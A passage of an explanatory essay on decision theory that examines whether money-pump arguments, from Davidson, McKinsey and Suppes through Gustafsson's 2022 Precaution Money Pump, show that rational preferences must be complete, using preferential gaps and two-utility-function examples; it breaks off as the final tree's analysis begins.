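# Do Money-Pump Arguments Establish the Completeness Axiom?

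## Completeness, preferential gaps and money pumps

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a numerical utility to each possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out conditions on preferences under which an agent can be described this way. One of these conditions is completeness, which requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Theorists, including von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves, have long doubted this condition.

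A money-pump argument can defend a condition on rational preferences by describing a series of offers, known in advance, through which an agent that violates the condition pays for something it could have kept for free. Whether such an argument works for completeness is still disputed. Since 2023 the dispute has also concerned artificial intelligence, because some predictions about advanced AI systems assume that they will maximise expected utility.

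### The four axioms

Preferences here are between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A 50% chance of a holiday is a prospect, and so is a guaranteed holiday.

The basic relation is "at least as preferred as", written X ≽ Y. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. The expression pX + (1−p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. In the versions that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses in his book (Gustafsson (2022), *Money-Pump Arguments*), the axioms are these:

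- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent ranks every pair.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A high enough chance of the best prospect makes the risk of the worst worth taking, and a low enough chance does not.

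The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links these axioms to numbers. An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all prospects X and Y,

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ P(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y) · u(o),

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The preferences fix u completely once someone has chosen a zero point and a unit, much as with a temperature scale.

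An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters, and we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. These utilities summarise the agent's preferences, and need not correspond to any quantity that the agent consults when choosing.

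The "only if" half of the theorem matters most for what follows, and the part about completeness has a short proof. Given any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other. So if expected utilities represent an agent's preferences, the agent ranks every pair of prospects, and an agent with even one unranked pair cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid was an appropriate idealisation (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without the axiom, went further. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".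 He questioned whether a rational person must have a definite comparison for every possible pair of lotteries.

### Two ways of having no preference

For any pair of prospects, X ≽ Y either holds or fails, and so does Y ≽ X. That leaves four cases.

| X ≽ Y | Y ≽ X | Relation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | fails | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| fails | holds | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
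| holds | holds | indifference | X ∼ Y |
| fails | fails | preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

Completeness rules out the bottom row and nothing else. An agent that satisfies it may be indifferent between as many things as it likes.

One might argue that the bottom row is empty, and so completeness needs no defence. On this view, an agent offered X and Y has to choose something. It prefers whichever it reliably takes, and if it wavers or tosses a coin, it must be indifferent.

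Whether forced choice establishes completeness depends on what a preference is. Economists who work with "revealed preference" identify preference with choice, or with a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, completeness then holds automatically, given that the agent must choose. But most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and a forced choice is weak evidence of a judgement. Someone who must choose between making two more people literate and enabling two more people to live to sixty may choose arbitrarily, which is as compatible with a preferential gap as with indifference. The argument is too quick even for a strict behaviourist, since wavering over a single pair looks the same whether the agent has a gap or is indifferent. Telling the two apart also requires looking at choices over neighbouring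 pairs.

Completeness does not require an agent to store a ranking of every possible pair of prospects, which no finite mind could do. On Gustafsson's account, a preference is a disposition to arrive at a certain mental ranking if one were to compare the two things. A pocket calculator similarly has a procedure for working out each sum rather than holding every sum in memory. An agent that has never thought about some pair therefore need not have a gap there. It has a gap if it would compare the two and still rank neither as at least as preferred as the other.

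### The souring test

The effect of small changes distinguishes indifference from a gap. A sweetening of a prospect X, written X+, is the same as X except that it is certain to be slightly better in one respect the agent cares about. A souring, written X−, is instead certain to be slightly worse in one such respect.

Two cases from the 2023 debate illustrate the test. In one, an agent chooses between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, and does not prefer either. Adding a bill to one pot makes the agent prefer that pot, and removing a bill from it instead makes the agent prefer the other. Any change, however slight, gives the agent a preference, which shows that it was indifferent between the original pots.

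In the other case, the agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and their own long-lost wedding album, and again prefers neither. The egg plus a dollar is better than the egg alone, but the agent may still not prefer it to the album. Taking a dollar away from the egg may also fail to create a preference. If the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. The agent therefore has a preferential gap between the two.

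Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. It tacitly assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the egg and the album. It strictly prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg, so by transitivity it must strictly prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. It does not, so it is not indifferent between the egg and the album. Since it has no strict preference between them either, it must have a preferential gap. Without transitivity, the agent could be indifferent without contradiction.

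Raleigh makes this point in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* by running the argument backwards. If we assume completeness, an agent that prefers neither the egg nor the album must be indifferent between them. But it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg and not to the album, which violates transitivity. The same three judgements therefore count against whichever axiom one is more willing to give up. Raleigh also notes the more orthodox response that a fully rational agent would not have these judgements and would merely be uncertain which object was better.

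*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) identifies how much transitivity the test needs for three sorts of change: small improvements, small worsenings, and changes to which the agent is indifferent. Each sort needs a particular fragment of transitivity to show a gap between the original pair. For an improvement, the fragment is that if X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ≻ Z. A weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough to show that there is a gap somewhere among the three options, though not where. It rules out any chain of "at least as preferred" steps from X to Y when the agent strictly prefers Y to X. Without it, the judgements fit a ranking with no gaps and no cycle of strict preferences, in which the agent is indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, but prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg.

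An agent that really has the egg-and-album pattern is not an expected utility maximiser on either reading, because the theorem requires both completeness and transitivity. The ambiguity does matter for anyone who wants to use the pattern as proof that rational preferences can be incomplete, since they need a separate reason to accept transitivity.

Gustafsson instead makes the test part of the definition of a preferential gap. If we relabelled all the indifferences of an expected-utility maximiser as gaps, the agent would nominally violate completeness, but it would behave as before and be no easier to exploit. If such relabelling were enough to create gaps, completeness would have no practical content. He therefore stipulates that a gap must survive at least some souring of one of the two prospects, and he counts the agent as indifferent between any two prospects that fail this test.

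### Several utility functions at once

A single utility function cannot describe an agent with gaps, but a set of utility functions can. The agent has X ≽ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every function u in the set. McCarthy and colleagues call this a multi-representation. One can think of each function as a way of trading off the things the agent cares about, and the agent treats none of these ways as the correct one.

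Two functions are enough for the arguments below. Let A and B be sure outcomes with scores A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10), where the first number is the score on the first function and the second is the score on the second function. Each souring lowers both scores by 1.

| Prospect | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| A− | 9 | −1 |
| A−− | 8 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| B− | −1 | 9 |

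A scores higher than B on the first function and lower on the second, so neither is at least as preferred as the other, and there is a preferential gap between them (A ∥ B). Indifference would require equal scores on both functions. The gap remains when A− replaces A, because A− scores 9 to B's 0 on the first function and −1 to B's 10 on the second. But A scores higher than A− on both functions, so A ≻ A−.

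The agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, yet it strictly prefers A to A−. A money pump for completeness exploits this combination. Transitivity would rule it out if the agent were indifferent in the first two comparisons, but if those are preferential gaps, the agent's "at least as preferred" relation is still transitive.

The gap is wide but limited. After nine sourings A has become (1, −9), still ahead of B on the first function. A tenth souring brings it to (0, −10), level with B on the first function and behind on the second, so the agent now strictly prefers B. An agent can lack a preference between an egg and an album and still prefer the album to a sufficiently damaged egg.

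Giving up completeness need not mean giving up the rest of expected utility theory. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that preferences over lotteries which satisfy the other standard axioms can be represented by a set of utility functions, provided that the space of prizes is well behaved (technically, a compact metric space). They also proved that this set is unique in a precise sense. McCarthy and colleagues found that, in more abstract settings, independence and a standard form of continuity do not always guarantee such a representation, though they do when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

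The model has a drawback when it is applied to lotteries. Suppose the agent compares a coin toss between A and B, with expected scores (5, 5), to a sure outcome C = (4, 4). The toss scores higher on both functions, so by the unanimity rule the agent strictly prefers it to C. Yet there is a gap between A and C, and another between B and C, so the agent prefers the toss to C without preferring either of its possible outcomes to C. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, bases an objection on a case with this structure, in which a consumer has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. He proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that a strict preference for one lottery over another requires a strict preference for some possible outcome of the first over some possible outcome of the second. Given enough incompleteness, this principle conflicts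 with independence. Lederman keeps the incompleteness and gives up independence, which amounts to rejecting the set-of-utilities model as a general theory. His objection does not affect the comparisons among A, B and their sourings, because those are between sure outcomes.

### Decision trees and dominated strategies

Money-pump arguments concern series of choices, and a decision tree is a map of such a series. The points where the agent chooses are nodes, the branches leaving a node are its options there, and the prospects at the tips are what it can end up with. By convention an agent that goes up accepts an offer and one that goes down declines it. Here is a small tree with the prospects from the table:

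```
node 1 ─┬─ up ──── node 2 ─┬─ up ──── A−  (9, −1)
        │                  └─ down ── B   (0, 10)
        └─ down ── A  (10, 0)
```

The agent starts with A. At node 1 it can keep A, or give it up and go on to node 2, where it chooses between A− and B. We assume that its preferences don't change and that it knows the whole tree before it makes its first choice. If it didn't know the tree, a loss would prove little, since anyone can lose to an opponent who knows more.

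An agent with this knowledge can use backward induction. It predicts what it would choose at the last node and treats that choice as the result of going on. An ordinary expected utility maximiser that reasons this way never ends up with A−, whichever of the two functions it uses. If it uses only the first, it would choose A− at node 2, because A− scores 9 and B scores 0. At node 1 it therefore compares A− with A, which scores 10, and keeps A. If it uses only the second, it would choose B at node 2, because B scores 10 and A− scores −1. At node 1 it therefore compares B with A, which scores 0, so it goes up and ends with B.

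Gustafsson makes explicit an assumption behind this method, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, that the rational status of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node. So when the agent chooses between A− and B at node 2, it doesn't matter that it previously held A.

Backward induction does not work for an agent that uses both functions and requires unanimity. The agent has a preferential gap between A− and B, so its preferences permit either choice at node 2, and at node 1 it cannot predict which one it will make. If it goes up at both nodes, it ends with A−.

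That pair of choices is a dominated strategy. A course of action is dominated if an alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The agent could have kept A from the start, and A is better than A− on both functions. If the agent had gone up and then down, it would have ended with B, which is worse than A on the first function but better on the second, so this course is not dominated. Because domination depends on the agent's alternatives, an agent that takes A− when A was never available has not pursued a dominated strategy.

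### What a theorem proves and what a money pump argues

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem. It takes the axioms, including completeness, as given and shows that preferences which satisfy them are equivalent to maximising some utility function. It involves no trades, exploiter or losses, and it gives no reason why an agent should have complete preferences.

A money-pump argument, in Gustafsson's formulation, is meant to show that an otherwise rational agent that violates some requirement would, in some possible situation, end up paying for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decision problem it faced. In his opening example, a dean charges a professor for each swap in a series that ends with the professor back on the original contract. Gustafsson infers from the loss that something is wrong with the preferences that led to it.

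That inference needs premises of its own. One is that knowingly paying for what one could keep for free is irrational. Another is that preferences which would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, so it is no defence that nobody will ever make these offers. Others, such as Decision-Tree Separability, concern how a rational agent moves through a decision tree. Anyone who accepts a theorem's axioms must accept its conclusion, but each of these premises is a claim about rationality that a reasonable person might reject. Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for the completeness argument. Someone who rejects any one of them can accept the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and still maintain that a rational agent may have a gap between A and B.

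## Early money pumps and why they miss preferential gaps

The first published money pump targeted cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers later refined it to work even on agents who foresee the whole scheme. But the refined version needs a strict preference at every step, and an agent with a preferential gap may lack one where the exploiter needs it. Early schemes that targeted gaps directly could leave an agent open to exploitation, but could not force it to pay.

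### The professor and the department head

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, proposed axioms for a rational ranking of options. They defended the transitivity of strict preference with a story, which they credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring. A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the difference in salary between those two is large enough to outweigh rank. If A, B and C are the jobs from highest to lowest rank, his preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

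Davidson and his co-authors first object that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally. On their account, a choice is rational only if the agent prefers no other option to the one chosen, but Mr. S. prefers another job to whichever one he picks.

The department head then sees that Mr. S. prefers B to C, and lets him have the associate professorship for $25. He next offers the full professorship on similar terms, and Mr. S. pays another $25. As Mr. S. walks away satisfied, the department head calls him back, having just realised that Mr. S. would rather have C than A. The story ends there, but a third payment would return Mr. S. to the assistant professorship with less money than before, and the trades could begin again.

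The name "money pump" came a decade later. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson traces it to a 1965 survey by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. He also doubts that the 1955 story was originally an argument about paying for what one could have kept for free. It may only have illustrated that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made.

In the same paper, Davidson and colleagues also assume completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare every two options in a ranking. They concede that this "may be thought excessive" and wonder whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They reply that the axiom only concerns the options in a given set, so we can read it as limiting the set to things the agent can compare. This protects the axiom from counterexamples by narrowing what the theory covers, but it gives someone who cannot compare the statue with the opera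 no reason to start comparing them. The department head never tries to make money from such a person.

### Foresight and the Upfront Money Pump

Mr. S. judges each offer as if it were the last. An agent that knows the offers in advance can do better. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) shows this with a version that has only one payment. The agent starts with A. The exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, and finally A− for B, where A− is A minus a payment small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. Refusing any offer ends the series.

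Backward induction starts with the last offer, where the agent would take A− rather than keep B. Accepting the middle offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leaves the agent with C. It prefers C to A−, so it would refuse. Accepting the opening offer therefore leads to C, which the agent prefers to A, so it makes only that trade and pays nothing.

In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way round this with an exploiter who repeats any offer the agent turns down, up to three offers in all. Backward induction then leads the agent to make all three trades and end up with A−. But the reasoning depends on what the agent would do at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. An agent at such a node would have evidence of its own irrationality and might no longer trust itself to choose well later. Without that trust, it would have no firm prediction of its later choices to reason back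 from.

The Upfront Money Pump, the new scheme of 2020, avoids the problem by asking for the payment first. The agent again holds A, and each time it declines an offer it goes on to the next:

```
node 1 ─┬─ up ──── A−
        └─ down ── node 2 ─┬─ up ──── B
                           └─ down ── node 3 ─┬─ up ──── C

└─ down ── A
```

At node 3 the agent chooses between C and A. It prefers C, so it would go up.

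At node 2, going up yields B. Going down leads to node 3, where the agent would take C, so the agent is in effect choosing between B and C. It prefers B, so it would go up again.

At node 1, going up yields A− and going down leads to B. The agent prefers A− to B, so it goes up and pays to keep what it already had.

Each of these choices ends the series, so the argument doesn't have to assume that the agent would trust itself after a mistake. Suppose a rational agent could reach node 3. At node 2 it would expect to take C at node 3, and because it prefers B to C, moving on would have been irrational. So a rational agent that reached node 2 would take B. At node 1 the agent would foresee this, and because it prefers A− to B, moving on to node 2 would also be irrational. The argument assumes only that the agent stays rational, and expects to, at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice.

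The loss can be large. If the agent would always pay one cent more for the option it prefers, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the series until the agent pays more than a million dollars at the first node.

### Why a gap stops the pump

The argument uses three strict preferences: C over A at node 3, B over C at node 2, and A− over B at node 1. If we replace any of them with a gap, the agent no longer has to pay.

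Suppose the gap is between C and A. At node 3 the agent might then take C or keep A. At node 2 it has to choose between B and going on to node 3, where it may end up with C, which is worse than B, or A, which is better. Its preferences don't require it to take B, so they don't require it to take A− at node 1 either, since it might keep A for free by declining every offer.

If the gap is between B and C, the agent might take either B or C after declining at node 1. It prefers C to A−, so again it has a reason to decline. If the gap is between A− and B, it can decline at node 1 and then, at node 2, take B, which it does not rank below A−.

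These three agents have a gap and also violate transitivity. An agent that violates only completeness is even less vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump. The agent with two utility functions from the background section strictly prefers X to Y only if X scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one. The sum of X's two scores is then greater than the sum of Y's. The cycle that the pump needs, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, would require A's sum to be greater than itself, so this agent cannot have such a cycle, however many gaps it has.

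### Aumann's doubt

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of utility theory's axioms, long before anyone tried to give a money-pump argument for it.

In one of his examples, which Gustafsson recounts, someone prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee. They can choose between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that yields either coffee or tea. If coffee is very likely, they prefer the cocoa, and if coffee is very unlikely, they prefer the lottery. In between, they may have a preferential gap over a whole range of probabilities, rather than a single probability at which they are indifferent and their preference switches.

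Two utility functions can produce such a range. Let tea score 10 and coffee 0 on both, and let cocoa score 4 on one and 7 on the other. A lottery that gives coffee with probability p and tea otherwise has an expected score of 10(1 − p) on both functions. The agent prefers the lottery if p is 30% or less, and the cocoa if p is 60% or more. The two functions rank the options differently if p is between 30% and 60%. At 50%, for instance, the lottery scores 5, which is higher than cocoa's score on the first function but lower than its score on the second.

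This undermines the usual way of measuring utility. In the holiday example of the background section, we adjusted the probability in a lottery until the lottery was exactly as attractive as a sure outcome, then used that probability to assign the outcome a utility. For Aumann's drinker, there may be no such probability, and so no single utility for cocoa. If the drinker has made no mistake, then completeness is a convenient assumption rather than a requirement of rationality. A money pump that forced the drinker to pay would be a reason to think that rationality does require completeness.

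### Pumps aimed at gaps

The simplest attempt uses the tree from the background section that ends in A, B or A−. *Money-Pump Arguments* names it the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to a 1997 essay by the philosopher Ruth Chang. A and B are again the outcomes with scores (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the agent holds A. The exploiter offers B for A and then, if the agent accepts, offers A− for B.

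| Trade | Change on first function | Change on second function |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | −10 | +10 |
| B for A− | +9 | −11 |
| Both trades together | −1 | −1 |

Each trade brings a gain on one function and a loss on the other, so the agent has no preference against making it. Together, the trades leave the agent one point lower on both functions, so making both is a dominated strategy. The scheme does target preferential gaps in particular, because an agent with transitive preferences that was indifferent between A and B would strictly prefer B to A− and refuse the second trade.

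But the agent's preferences don't require either trade. It may keep A, or accept B and stop there. If it tossed a fair coin at each offer, it would end with A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and A− a quarter of the time. If the agent stops at B, the exploiter has only swapped B for A, which may not serve the exploiter's interests and doesn't go against the agent's.

Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza introduced terms for this difference in 2010. In a forcing money pump, rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. In a non-forcing pump, going along is never irrational, but the agent could also rationally refuse at one or more steps. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing for an agent with cyclic preferences, and the Single-Souring Money Pump is non-forcing for an agent with a gap.

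One argument by Davidson and colleagues for the transitivity of indifference is also non-forcing. They imagined a man who regards neighbouring options in a long sequence as equal in value but thinks the first option better than the last. They wrote that he will exchange the first for the last in a series of equal swaps. He may, but because he is indifferent he can also refuse to swap, and then he loses nothing.

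An agent can avoid being exploited by a non-forcing pump without acting against its preferences. It might adopt an extra rule for choosing between options it doesn't rank, such as the philosopher Elliott Thornley's later rule against taking anything worse than an option one has already turned down. In Chang's tree, the agent can protect itself more simply by looking ahead. Giving up A can lead to A−, which is worse than A, or to B, which the agent doesn't prefer to A, so a cautious agent has a reason to keep A from the start. Martin Peterson argued in 2007 that a rational agent must be free to make the first trade. Gustafsson replies that Peterson tacitly assumes that the agent judges the trade without looking ahead.

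An older tree defeats this kind of caution. Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, was replying to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who had argued that an agent gets into trouble over a series of choices if it gives up independence, but can avoid that trouble if it gives up a complete ranking instead. Hammond opposed weakening expected utility theory in either way. In what Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump, both branches at node 1 lead to a further choice:

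```
node 1 ─┬─ up ──── node 2 ─┬─ up ──── A−  (9, −1)
        │                  └─ down ── B   (0, 10)
        └─ down ── node 3 ─┬─ up ──── B−  (−1, 9)
                           └─ down ── A   (10, 0)
```

The agent has a preferential gap between A− and B, and another between B− and A, so its preferences don't settle either later choice. If it goes up at node 1, it may end with A− when it could have had A by going down. If it goes down, it may end with B− when it could have had B by going up. Neither option at node 1 avoids this risk. If the agent tossed a coin to make the later choice, it would have a 50% chance of a dominated result on either branch.

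The scheme is still a poor way to make money. Suppose the agent begins with A. The exploiter collects a payment for nothing only if the agent goes up twice and ends with A−. If the agent ends with B or B−, the exploiter must give up B. The pump is also non-forcing, since the agent can still rationally choose A or B at the later nodes.

An agent that takes B− when it could have had B has done worse than it could have, whether or not an exploiter profits. Gustafsson does not treat every such result as proof of irrationality, because in some cases with infinitely many offers, even an agent with clearly rational preferences makes a series of choices that leaves it with less than it could have had. He thinks that giving an exploiter a free gain is a separate and more worrying failure. His argument is a reasonable ground for setting infinite cases aside, but Hammond's tree has only three nodes.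 Someone who objects to dominated strategies even when no exploiter gains will find it more troubling than Gustafsson does.

### How little avoiding pumps implies

All these schemes test whether an agent with some defect in its preferences can avoid exploitation. One can also assume that an agent never falls for a money pump and work out what else must be true of it.

Invulnerability is a weak requirement on its own. An agent that refused every trade would never lose anything, but if it held A− it would also refuse a free upgrade to A. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) define invulnerability formally and add a second requirement, maximal opportunism, which, as the name suggests, is about making the most of available opportunities. They prove that behaviour can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions.

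To get back to the standard theory, they add two conditions. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that the agent chooses as if from an ordering (a complete and transitive ranking). The agent also obeys the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence which says that a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which both have the same result.

Given this result, a defender of completeness cannot rely only on the claim that agents do well to avoid money pumps, because an agent can avoid them all, and be as opportunist as Cubitt and Sugden require, without having anything like complete preferences. The defender also needs premises about how a rational agent chooses, and has to argue for them separately. The result does not rule out a forcing pump for completeness, since such a pump may rely on premises of this kind. One such premise is Decision-Tree Separability,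 and an agent that escapes every pump may do so by violating it.

### Incomplete or indeterminate

Money pumps were first used to argue for transitivity, and that argument also has a gap. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump applies only to cycles of strict preference, but transitivity rules out other patterns too. For example, an agent might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet prefer A to C.

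To reach such agents, Gustafsson had proposed in 2010 to turn the pattern into a strict cycle of lotteries. Three states of the world, each with some chance of occurring, determine which option a lottery pays out:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A | B | C |
| L2 | B | C | A |
| L3 | C | A | B |

In states 1 and 2, the agent is indifferent between the outcomes of L1 and L2. In state 3, L2 yields A and L1 yields C, and the agent prefers A to C. A dominance principle requires preferring a lottery that is better in some state and at least as good in every other, so the agent prefers L2 to L1. By the same reasoning, it prefers L3 to L2 and L1 to L3, which creates a strict cycle that an exploiter can pump.

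Mongin objects that the agent's preferences may vary with the state. His example is a rock climber who does not know how fit they will be in a year. They are indifferent between three mountains if they are in excellent or mediocre shape, and the troublesome pattern appears only if they are in fair shape. With these preferences, there are too few strict preferences to complete the cycle. Mongin concludes that the extended argument is valid but restricted in scope.

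A preferential gap blocks the construction more directly. Suppose the agent has a gap between A and B instead of indifference, with everything else unchanged. In state 1, L1 yields A and L2 yields B, and neither prize is at least as good as the other, so the dominance principle does not apply to the two lotteries. Nor does it apply in the other two comparisons, since each pairs A with B in some state. The agent still violates transitivity, because it prefers A to C and is indifferent between C and B without preferring A to B. But the exploiter can no longer get a cycle from the lotteries.

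So a defender of transitivity has to know whether apparent preferential gaps are real. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) discusses someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and is unwilling to say that either is at least as preferred as the other. On one interpretation, the person's preferences are incomplete, and neither career is at least as preferred as the other. On the other interpretation, their preferences are indeterminate. The person either prefers one career or is indifferent, but there is no fact about which of these is true. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may only be indeterminate.

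Completeness matters here because it turns a missing weak preference into a strict preference the other way. Suppose that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, but not X ≽ Z. If the agent's preferences are complete, it must strictly prefer Z to X. Its preferences then form a cycle with at least one strict preference (X ≽ Y ≽ Z ≻ X), which a money pump can exploit. If its preferences can be incomplete, the agent may instead have a preferential gap between X and Z, and then no preference for Z over X closes the cycle.

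Indeterminacy does not break the circle in this way. A common model of it uses several complete rankings, each a candidate for the agent's real one. The two utility functions in the background section could be treated as candidates, instead of requiring both to agree before the agent has a preference. On every candidate ranking, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them. If every candidate violates transitivity, then each contains a circle with a strict preference in it. It is then determinate that some series of offers would exploit the agent, though it may be indeterminate which one.

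A money-pump defence of expected utility theory has to establish completeness first. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes both, and the argument for continuity assumes all three. Gustafsson's 2022 pump for completeness, which he designed to be forcing, therefore can't rely on any of the other axioms.

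## Gustafsson's 2022 money pump for completeness

An agent with preferential gaps can escape the simple money pumps by looking ahead and refusing the first offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution in one simple kind of case. He then describes a longer series of offers in which an agent that is cautious in this way has to pay at the first node.

### The precaution principle

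The simple case is the small tree from the background section. The agent holds A and can either keep it or go on to a choice between A− and B. It prefers A to A− but doesn't prefer B to A−. Under Gustafsson's principle of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, the agent must keep A. More generally, suppose an agent knows the whole tree and can take X or go on to a choice between Y and X−, where X− is a souring of X that it likes less. If it doesn't prefer Y to X−, it must take X.

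For an agent with complete and transitive preferences, this adds nothing. If such an agent doesn't prefer Y to X−, then it likes X− at least as much as Y. Since it prefers X to X−, it also prefers X to Y, so it prefers X to anything it could get by moving on.

The principle can affect which choices are allowed when an agent's preferences have gaps. The agent with two utility functions has no preference between A (10, 0) and B (0, 10), so swapping one directly for the other would go against none of its preferences. But the principle forbids the agent from trading A for B if it would first pass through a node where it could also choose A− (9, −1).

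### Deriving the principle

The quick argument for this kind of caution is the one from the previous section, that giving up A has a possible downside and no upside. Gustafsson uses this reasoning to support a more general rule, precautionary backward induction, but he considers it slightly less conclusive than his derivation of the narrower principle. The derivation has four premises:

- The Irrationality of Single Sourings: if an agent that knows the tree passes up X and then chooses X−, the two choices taken together are irrational.
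- Rational Decomposition: if an agent makes an irrational series of choices, and its beliefs and preferences are not irrational, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
- Decision-Tree Separability: the rational status of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node.
- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice, a belief or a preference is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It may depend on what the agent now expects to choose.

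The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an agent goes up at node 1 of the small tree, giving up A, and that nothing about its choices, beliefs or preferences is irrational. We don't know what it will choose at node 2, but we can work out what would follow if it chose A−.

1. Its beliefs and preferences would be the same as they actually are, because a different choice at node 2 would not change the past. By Future-Choice Independence, they would still not be irrational.
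2. The agent would have passed up A and chosen A−. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, this pair of choices would be irrational.
3. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the two choices would then be irrational.
4. The second choice would not be. At node 2 only A− and B remain, and the agent does not prefer B. By Decision-Tree Separability, nothing else matters to the status of that choice.
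5. So the first choice would be irrational.
6. By Future-Choice Independence, the status of the first choice can't vary with the second. Going up at node 1 is therefore irrational even if the agent goes on to choose B.

The last line contradicts the supposition, so an agent that goes up at node 1 is always irrational in some way.

Someone might object to step 4 because an agent that has given up A could reason that this choice only made sense as a way to get B, so it must now choose B. Gustafsson calls this forward induction, which means deliberating on the assumption that one's past choices were rational. He replies that the loss of A is a sunk cost once the agent reaches node 2. He also argues that an agent that ends up with A− has no reason to regret turning down B, which it does not prefer to A−, but does have reason to regret giving up A.

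Gustafsson defends Rational Decomposition on the ground that we make choices one at a time. If a series of choices were irrational although no single choice in it was, the agent would not do anything wrong at any moment, so the prohibition on the series could never guide it. An objector who says that the last choice is wrong because it completes the forbidden series concedes that a single choice is irrational, as Rational Decomposition requires.

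Gustafsson changed his mind about the premise Future-Choice Independence. In 2016 he argued that going up at node 1 is irrational if the agent later takes A−, but permissible if it later takes B. That view accepts steps 1 to 5 and rejects step 6. By 2022 he found it implausible that later events could settle whether an earlier choice was rational. His 2022 argument depends on this change, because on the 2016 view an agent that goes up and then takes B has done nothing wrong, and there is no general duty of precaution.

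### The four offers

The Precaution Money Pump adds two prospects to the earlier ones, B−, a souring of B, and A−−, a souring of A−. The agent starts with A. At each node it can trade A for another prospect, which ends the series, or decline and go on.

```
node 1 ─┬─ up ──── A−  (9, −1)
        └─ down ── node 2 ─┬─ up ──── A−−  (8, −2)
                           └─ down ── node 3 ─┬─ up ──── B  (0, 10)

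└─ down ── node 4 ─┬─ up ──── B−  (−1, 9)

└─ down ── A   (10, 0)
```

An agent that declines all four offers keeps A and pays nothing. Backward induction starts from the last node.

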